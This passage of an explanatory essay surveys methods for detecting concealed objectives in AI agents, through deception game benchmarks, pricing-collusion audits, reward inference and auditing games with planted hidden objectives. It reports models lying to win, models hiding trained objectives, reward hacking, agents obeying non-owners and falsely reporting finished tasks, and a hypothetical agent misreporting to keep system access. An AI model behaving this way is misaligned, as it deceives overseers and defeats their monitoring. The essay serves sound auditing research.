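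The newest results come from Blood on the Clocktower, in which a hidden Demon kills a player each night and the good team tries to execute the Demon by day. Many players have special powers, and some of the information they receive is false. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games for *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, with a rating that implies it would win about 92% of games against Claude Opus 4.6, which was released seven months earlier.

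If Astra played each side equally often, it would have to win at least 84% of its games as evil to reach 92% overall. Opus 4.6 would therefore beat an evil team of Astras in at most about one game in six. These ratings are based on wins, so they don't measure how many innocent players a team executed.

Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard, gives some idea of how often players miss the Demon and how often they accuse innocent players. Its good teams won 931 of 1,560 games (60%), so the Demon escaped in roughly two games out of five. They also executed the Saint, an innocent player whose execution makes the evil team win, 71 times. That count covers only the most damaging false accusations.

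One of Patel's games shows how an accurate accusation can mislead. Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who receives clues about who is evil, and accused an evil teammate who had offered to be accused. The good team executed him, and another player's power confirmed that he had been evil. The good players then trusted the Demon for the rest of the game. If a real Investigator's accusation proves correct 90% of the time and impostors accuse a teammate 10% of the time, a correct accusation multiplies the odds that the accuser is the real Investigator by 9. That factor falls to 1.8 if impostors accuse a teammate half the time.

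### Does detection keep pace with deception?

Early tests suggested that as models improved, they would mostly get better at lying. In the murder game in *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons, apparently because it was more persuasive. GPT-4o's traitors survived so often that Curvo similarly suggests deception may improve faster than detection.

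In Curvo's games, GPT-4o's traitors faced only GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the results whether the traitors lied well or the faithful players were easy to fool. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to pit GPT-4o's traitors against other models' faithful players, and other models' traitors against GPT-4o's faithful players.

Larger tests with mixed opponents don't show deception outpacing detection. In LieCraft, the models that accused more accurately also tended to be better saboteurs. Claude was the most successful defector, but it defected so rarely that its record covers far fewer missions than most. Across the 27 model settings on Clocktower Radio's leaderboard, win rates as good and as evil correlate at about 0.73. According to Blanco's (2026) summary of Patel's results, *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, OpenAI's models lead because of how they play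 as good, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence. As evil players, they are almost level with Anthropic's.

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) separates skill at deception from skill at detection more directly, using more than 8,700 games of Among Us. In this game, impostors kill crew members, and the surviving players debate whom to eject. The 21 models had to state whom they suspected during these debates, so Mirakhor could measure whether an impostor's words had changed anyone's mind. Among models with public weights, larger ones were better at detection but not at deception. Win-based ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with detection skill for the crew, but only 0.22 with deception skill for impostors. An impostor can win by avoiding witnesses, so a high win rate doesn't prove that a model lies well.

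A longer record of play also makes deception easier to detect, at least against most models. The Decoder reports on Werewolf games that the company Foaster ran with two wolves and four villagers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success at misleading villagers fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second, as more information came out, while GPT-5's stayed at 93%.

In these games, detection has roughly kept pace with deception when both sides use models of similar strength. The 92% figure for Astra against Opus 4.6 is less reassuring for anyone who plans to use an older, trusted model to monitor a newer one.

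### Scoring the guesses

A sensible first baseline for accuracy is an observer who knows only the base rate, meaning the share of players who have the hidden objective. In five-player Avalon, an observer who calls everyone loyal classifies 60% of the players correctly. If one agent in a hundred has a hidden objective, an observer who calls every agent loyal is correct 99% of the time but never identifies an agent that has one.

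Any probabilities an observer gives should also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the players given a 70% chance of being spies should turn out to be spies. Mirakhor found that the models' stated suspicions in Among Us were well calibrated. But calibration alone isn't enough, because an observer who gives every Avalon player a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about who the spies are.

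The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and the ability to tell players apart. It is the average squared difference between each player's estimated probability of being a spy and the truth (1 for a spy, 0 for a loyal player), so lower is better. Giving every player 40% scores 0.24. After the failed mission in the earlier example, the correct probabilities of 53% and 31% would score about 0.23 on average, only slightly better. An observer who became certain that players 1 and 2 were the spies would average about 0.38, much worse than the 0.24 from ignoring the mission.

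The games used for scoring should differ from those used to develop the method. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three social games. Against a much larger model, its win rate rose from 33% to 81% in those games, but only from 39% to 54% in three others.

### When almost everyone is innocent

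As with the poker colluders, false accusations can outnumber correct ones when guilty agents are rare, so they should be counted separately. Suppose a test catches 95% of agents with a concealed objective and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 agents have a concealed objective, the test would correctly flag about 95 agents and wrongly flag about 495.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
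|---|---|---|---|
| **Concealed objective** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No concealed objective** | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. In Avalon, where 40% of players are spies, 93% of the same test's alarms would be correct. If one agent in a thousand had a concealed objective, about 2% would be correct. Nobody knows how many deployed agents have concealed objectives, so an investigator should calculate the share of correct alarms for several plausible rates.

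The test is still useful for deciding which agents to investigate. It narrows 10,000 agents down to 590 while keeping 95 of the 100 with concealed objectives, and a cleared agent's chance of having one falls from 1% to about 0.05%. A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to 78% among agents that fail both, if the two tests' errors are independent. They may not be, since an honest agent that behaves oddly could fail both tests for the same reason.

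Lowering the rate of false alarms helps more than catching the last few guilty agents. If the test caught all 100 guilty agents, the share of alarms that were correct would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent agents instead of 5%, the share would rise to about 91%. But to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, an investigator would have to test about 3,000 innocent agents without a false alarm. Curvo's ten games included only 70 faithful players for each model.

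## Looking for concealed objectives in deployed agents

An auditor who suspects a deployed agent of having a concealed objective usually has less information than someone studying a game. Pricing programs are the closest to a game, because the auditor can see the moves (prices) and knows roughly what the payoff is (profit), while with language models even the payoff is unclear.

### Auditing pricing programs

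In simulations, programs that learn to set prices have often settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Prices alone can't prove collusion, because a seller's costs are private. A high price may mean that the seller is avoiding competition, or that its product is expensive to make.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit based on regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by charging different prices while its rivals kept theirs. The audit builds on the method that Nekipelov and colleagues used for advertisers. A competing seller should soon change its prices to capture these gains, but a colluding seller has to keep forgoing them to hold its price up.

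In their example, the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2 per unit. Each customer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one that is the better bargain, or neither if both cost too much. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.66 instead. Seller 1's average profit per customer from any price *p* up to 0.66 is then

(*p* − 0.1) × (0.942 − *p*).

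At 0.60 it earns 0.171. At 0.52, its best price, it would earn 0.177, so its regret is about 0.006.

The auditor doesn't know that the cost is 0.1. If the cost were *c*, the best price would be (*c* + 0.942)/2, which is 0.60 when *c* is 0.26. A seller with that cost would charge 0.60 without colluding and have no regret. The auditor therefore calculates the regret for every cost in a plausible range and uses the lowest. If the auditor accepts costs up to 0.3, seller 1 passes with a regret of zero. If the auditor knows that the cost is at most 0.15, the lowest possible regret is 0.003, and the seller would fail a strict enough audit.

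The result also depends on which alternatives the audit considers. *External regret* compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline, Long and Zhang show how a seller with inside information can pass that test while colluding. Suppose seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the price seller 2 charges. This earns it 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 from the best single price, so it has no external regret. *Calibrated regret* lets the auditor replace each price separately. If seller 1 replaced 0.66 with 0.60 and kept 0.30, it would earn 0.191, so this test detects the collusion.

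Later work supports the stricter test. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that two sellers can keep prices above the competitive level for much of the time with almost no external regret, even when neither has inside information. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), two standard algorithms that minimise external regret reached competitive prices in simulation, but the paper also proves that low external regret is compatible with collusive prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommends that regulators require sellers' algorithms to have calibrated regret that shrinks towards zero.

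To calculate regret, the auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. The original audit requires the seller to try every price occasionally and record how likely it was to choose each one. If the seller charges a price 5% of the time, each sale at that price counts as 20 sales, to make up for the rounds in which it charged something else. Hartline, Wang and Zhang drop the requirement to try every price. For a price the seller never tried, they assume it would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it tried. In their model, raising a price never increases sales, so this is the most the seller could have sold, and missing data can't help a colluding seller pass.

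A guaranteed result requires a very large amount of data. With 19 possible prices up to 0.95, each tried at least 1% of the time, a regret threshold of 0.006 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 1.8 trillion rounds. Less data may be enough in practice, but the researchers consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

They also ran the audit on two simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning. The sellers had the same costs as before and usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65. After a million rounds, seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, twice an example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was 0.003, so an auditor who considered that cost plausible would have passed the seller. The researchers therefore recommend investigating what costs are reasonable in the market.

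### What a failed pricing audit means

A seller can fail the audit without colluding, because a program that is bad at maximising profit also has high regret. Hartline, Long and Zhang accept this, but argue that regulators can reasonably require sellers to use a good pricing algorithm because such algorithms are available. They say that collusion without an express agreement is not in itself illegal under current US law, so the audit would be a new requirement rather than a way to prove an existing offence.

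A pass is also limited evidence about the program. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. The audit covers behavior in one run, and the program might behave differently in the next.

An auditor who can run the program could learn more. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) assumes that the auditor can query two fixed pricing programs for the prices they would set after any pair of previous prices. The auditor draws each pair as a point, with an arrow to the pair that would follow. In a competitive example with three possible prices, all nine points lead directly to the pair of low prices. In a collusive example, any departure from the high prices leads first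 to the low ones, as a punishment, and then back to the high ones. Most paths therefore pass through one point, and the auditor can detect this bottleneck without knowing the sellers' costs or even which prices are high.

The researchers tested this on 1,800 pairs of learned policies with 15 possible prices. Three measures of the graph's shape, including the bottleneck, correlated with how far profits exceeded the competitive level, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.67 in absolute value. These correlations are useful for choosing which sellers to investigate, but an auditor can't infer from them how many innocent sellers the method would flag. The measures also miss sellers that punish any price cut by keeping prices low forever. In the game with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the measures classify as competitive contain such a threat.

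Neither kind of audit identifies a concealed objective as the poker scores could. Mazrooei and colleagues' colluders had a payoff that included their partner's chips, whereas these pricing programs learned only from their own profit. Those that punish price cuts have found a collusive plan for pursuing an ordinary goal. The Q-learning sellers had no such plan, because they didn't remember their rival's prices and so couldn't punish a price cut. Hartline, Wang and Zhang attribute their high prices to errors in the programs' estimates of each price's value. An auditor who reports a concealed objective needs to distinguish between a goal, a plan and a mistake, though a regulator who wants to protect customers may not need to.

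### Reconstructing a language model's training reward

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They first train a *reward model* to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly,

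P(response after training) ∝ P(response before training) × exp(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Cicero's planner used the same kind of formula, with human habits in place of the earlier model.

An auditor can use this formula in reverse. If training makes one response four times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by β × ln(8), or about 2.1β. Several recent methods apply IRL to language models this way, comparing responses to the same prompt from before and after training. These methods can reveal only what the training changed, because a goal the model already had would influence both sets of responses and largely cancel out.

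*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range of possible rewards instead of one. It represents each response as a list of numbers taken from a language model and treats the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. The method searches for weights that score the later response above the earlier one, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of different weights over five batches of data.

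The main test used models that the researchers had trained to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier providing the reward. When they trained the original model again using the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. But training with the reward inferred from the first batch alone produced a model that avoided toxic words by writing incoherent text. On a second task, in which the true reward was for helpfulness, the inferred reward scored the later response higher in only about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

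The range of possible rewards narrowed with each batch, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that ambiguity was falling. But a narrower range is weak evidence that an estimate is right. In one comparison, updating in several rounds gave a far narrower range than updating once, but similar accuracy. The range also includes only weighted sums of the chosen numbers, so it could become very narrow around a wrong answer.

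*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the pairs of responses that an inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. Its method, *failure-aware IRL*, adds a correction to the reward and trains it on those pairs, requiring a clearer preference for the later response. Models retrained with the resulting reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

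Better predictions did not always mean a more accurate reward. One version of the method, which finds its failures without toxicity labels, ranked a non-toxic response above a toxic one 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the standard method it was based on. But its scores were further from the true reward, at a distance of 0.82 compared with 0.71. (The paper's text describes this version as the closest to the true reward, which contradicts its results table.) The version that came closest, at 0.63, used toxicity labels to find its failures. An auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't have such labels.

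Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, train a neural network to identify which one of five responses came from the trained model, when the other four came from the earlier model. The network's score for each response is the inferred reward. In tests on five known reward models, the inferred and true rewards ranked responses similarly, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. When the researchers trained new models on the inferred rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the originals' 46% to 49% of the time, close to the 50% that would indicate equal quality.

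They also compared their method with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses without first estimating a separate reward, and which copied the original's behaviour slightly better. As in the games, an observer can reproduce what an agent does without a separate account of what it is trying to achieve. But an auditor can inspect an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues split theirs into thousands of small features and looked for those that were unusually active in examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without giving a better response. The features they found included needless caveats and repetition. This step requires about 100 to 500 labelled examples of reward hacking, so the auditor must already have some idea of what to look for.

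*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a program that expresses objectives in plain language. It starts with saved copies of a model from different stages of training. It finds prompts for which the current list of objectives explains the reward scores badly, then uses another language model to generate new objectives from how the responses to those prompts changed. One such objective is "Increase response length and verbosity". Obj-Disco keeps the objective that best explains the remaining scores, checks that it can be scored consistently and changes predictably during training, and repeats.

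In a case study, the researchers trained a model with a publicly available reward model for helpfulness and ran Obj-Disco 34 times. In 20 of the runs, it found an objective that a language-model judge classified as misaligned, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts. Nobody had planted this objective, which makes the result more relevant to real audits. But this also means there was no known correct answer to check the results against, and the researchers did not report how often Obj-Disco finds such objectives in a model that has none. Using a fixed list of 15 candidate objectives turned up a misaligned one in 15 of 34 runs, so the advantage of Obj-Disco's open-ended search could be due to chance.

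| | Size of models tested | What the method needs | Was the objective known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Responses from before and after training | Yes |
| Patel and colleagues | 135 million to 410 million | The same, with toxicity labels for some versions | Yes |
| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly 7 billion | The same, with examples of reward hacking for the diagnosis | Yes |
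| Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin | 4 billion and 8 billion | Copies saved during training, and the reward scores | Only in the controlled tests |

Almost all of this evidence comes from single text responses. In the toxicity tests by Bou and colleagues, each response was about 20 tokens long, nobody replied to it, and the model had no later move to prepare for. A reward for polite text is visible in every response, but an agent that wants to help player B reveals this only in some hands, and may act against that goal for a while to avoid suspicion. None of the four studies tests whether its method would detect such an objective. The models also had no reason to hide what their training had rewarded.

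### Searching for a planted objective

Auditing games address concealment more directly. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other people try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of scoring well with reward models, even by exploiting their errors. They trained it on documents describing supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

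The model also exploited biases that it had read about but that the researchers had never rewarded it for exploiting. This is good evidence that it had a general objective and not just a set of learned habits. Psychologists move the water in a rat's maze to test for the same difference. Someone who had seen only the chocolate recipes could have predicted more chocolate, but not the model's behaviour on other subjects.

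Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing responses, and examined the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it didn't find the objective. Because only one team worked under that limit, its failure doesn't show that behaviour alone is insufficient. The training data also contained direct clues, so the other teams may not have needed to examine the internal activity.

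A 2026 successor, *AuditBench* by Sheshadri and colleagues, allows such comparisons on a larger scale. It contains 56 models with planted behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, which the models do not disclose when asked. An AI investigator examined them with different sets of tools. Those for reading internal activity sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with those that used another model to generate varied prompts. Some tools that gave useful evidence when tested separately did little to improve the investigator's conclusions. The difficulty of auditing a model also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a success rate from one set of these models may not apply to objectives that arise by accident.

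### Behaviour compared with internal activity

In principle, an auditor could use internal activity to distinguish agents that behave identically, such as an AI that wants to behave well and one that behaves well only because it suspects a test. The second might represent its suspicion internally, and the auditor could look for that representation without waiting for a situation where the two would act differently.

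The auditor also has to show that the representation influences what the agent does. Sobotka and colleagues found information about an opponent's card inside models that often didn't use it when they played. The CoinRun agent's value function likewise gave high scores to positions near a wall that the agent then ran through. A model may also represent an objective because it is reading about it or attributing it to someone else. The auditor can get stronger evidence by changing the representation and checking whether the agent's choices change as the suspected objective predicts.

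In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team will put less effort into explaining neural networks completely and more into safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. The team has made good progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A readable translation can still be wrong, so the auditor has to check it against other evidence.

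Internal and behavioural evidence are therefore most useful together. Suppose a translation suggests that an agent wants to keep a particular supplier. The auditor can set up matched tasks in which that supplier is sometimes the best choice and sometimes a poor one, and check whether the agent gives up quality or money to keep it. If it does, both kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. If it doesn't, the translation may have been wrong, or the agent may have recognised the test.

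### What changes outside games

The rules of poker define winning, but a customer-service agent's instructions may list speed, accuracy, politeness and cost without specifying how much each matters. An auditor has to decide how to value the agent's main task before measuring how much the agent sacrifices for a side objective. Instead of inventing a total payoff, it may help to report the trade-off in natural units, for example that an agent will pay up to 8% more to keep a supplier.

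Any list of possible objectives may also omit the true one. An open-ended search like Obj-Disco's reduces this risk, but someone still has to interpret what it finds. In a study, people who saw examples chosen by Obj-Disco identified the matching objective from four options 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

A deployed agent may also follow instructions from several people. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six language-model agents their own email accounts, chat access, file storage and control of a computer. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. An auditor who saw only the agent's actions might infer a concealed objective even though the agent was openly following someone else's request.

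Some agents also reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. In one case, an agent that was supposed to keep a secret had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its own email program without properly checking that the information was gone. A false report like this could be a lie, or it could come from a failed command or a misunderstanding of how email works. To separate these explanations, an auditor could compare tasks in which a false report would benefit the agent with equally difficult tasks in which it would not. If false reports are just as common in both, incompetence is the better explanation. When Shapira and colleagues write that an agent "believed" something, they mean only its visible behaviour and what it reported.

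An agent may have no stable goal to find. The agents in this study could schedule their own work, but they rarely did so to pursue a goal and usually asked people for instructions. That is weak evidence that they lacked goals, because the scheduling software often failed. They could also edit their own memory and operating instructions, so an accurate audit of a saved copy might be out of date for the agent in use a week later. An agent's behaviour can also vary between conversations, just as the models in *When Agents Lie* were honest in some games and not in others. If no single objective predicts behaviour across situations, the auditor should report that instead of averaging the results into a goal the agent never had.

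An agent that expects the auditor to act on a test's results may imitate an agent with a different objective, as in the poacher example. In an ordinary deployment, the auditor may be unable to make the test look like real work or to ensure that imitation would set back the agent's true objective. If so, good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence about what the agent would do elsewhere.

### What an auditor could responsibly report

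The wording of a finding should match the evidence behind it.

| Evidence | What an auditor could report |
|---|---|
| High regret at every plausible cost | The seller repeatedly missed chances to earn more, as a colluding seller or a poor optimiser would |
| An inferred reward that predicts new responses | Training favoured this kind of response to prompts like those tested |
| A consistent sacrifice in matched tasks | The agent gives up this much of one thing to get another in these conditions |
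| The same, plus an internal representation that changes the choice when altered | The agent represents this outcome and acts on the representation in these conditions |

Only the last two rows come close to identifying an objective, and even they don't show that the agent is concealing it. To show concealment, the auditor also needs evidence that the agent misrepresents the objective, for example by denying it when asked or by pursuing it less when it sees signs that someone is watching. The auditor should also rule out the possibility that the agent is following someone else's instruction.

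An auditor should report the agent's version, the access they had, the objectives they considered and their assumptions about the agent's competence. They should also report how well the leading explanation predicted behaviour in situations not used to choose it, and which rival explanations remain. Finally, they should run the same procedure on similar agents without the suspected objective and report how often it wrongly flags them, because false positives can outnumber true positives when concealed objectives are rare.

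Auditors also need to word negative results carefully. Suppose a method finds 60% of planted objectives and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a concealed objective, a negative result lowers this to about 4.5%. That figure is too low if real concealed objectives are harder to find than planted ones. The auditor could report that the method found no concealed objective and give its success rate on planted ones, but should not certify that the agent has none.

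Suppose an agent falsely reports success in 30 of 100 tasks where an honest report would make it lose access to a system, and in 4 of 100 otherwise identical tasks where it would keep its access. The auditor could report that the risk of losing access makes this version of the agent much more likely to give false reports. They could add that either a wish to keep its access or a habit of avoiding bad news when the stakes are high would explain the difference. To distinguish these explanations, the next test should use tasks where an honest report would have an equally serious consequence for the agent but would not affect its access.
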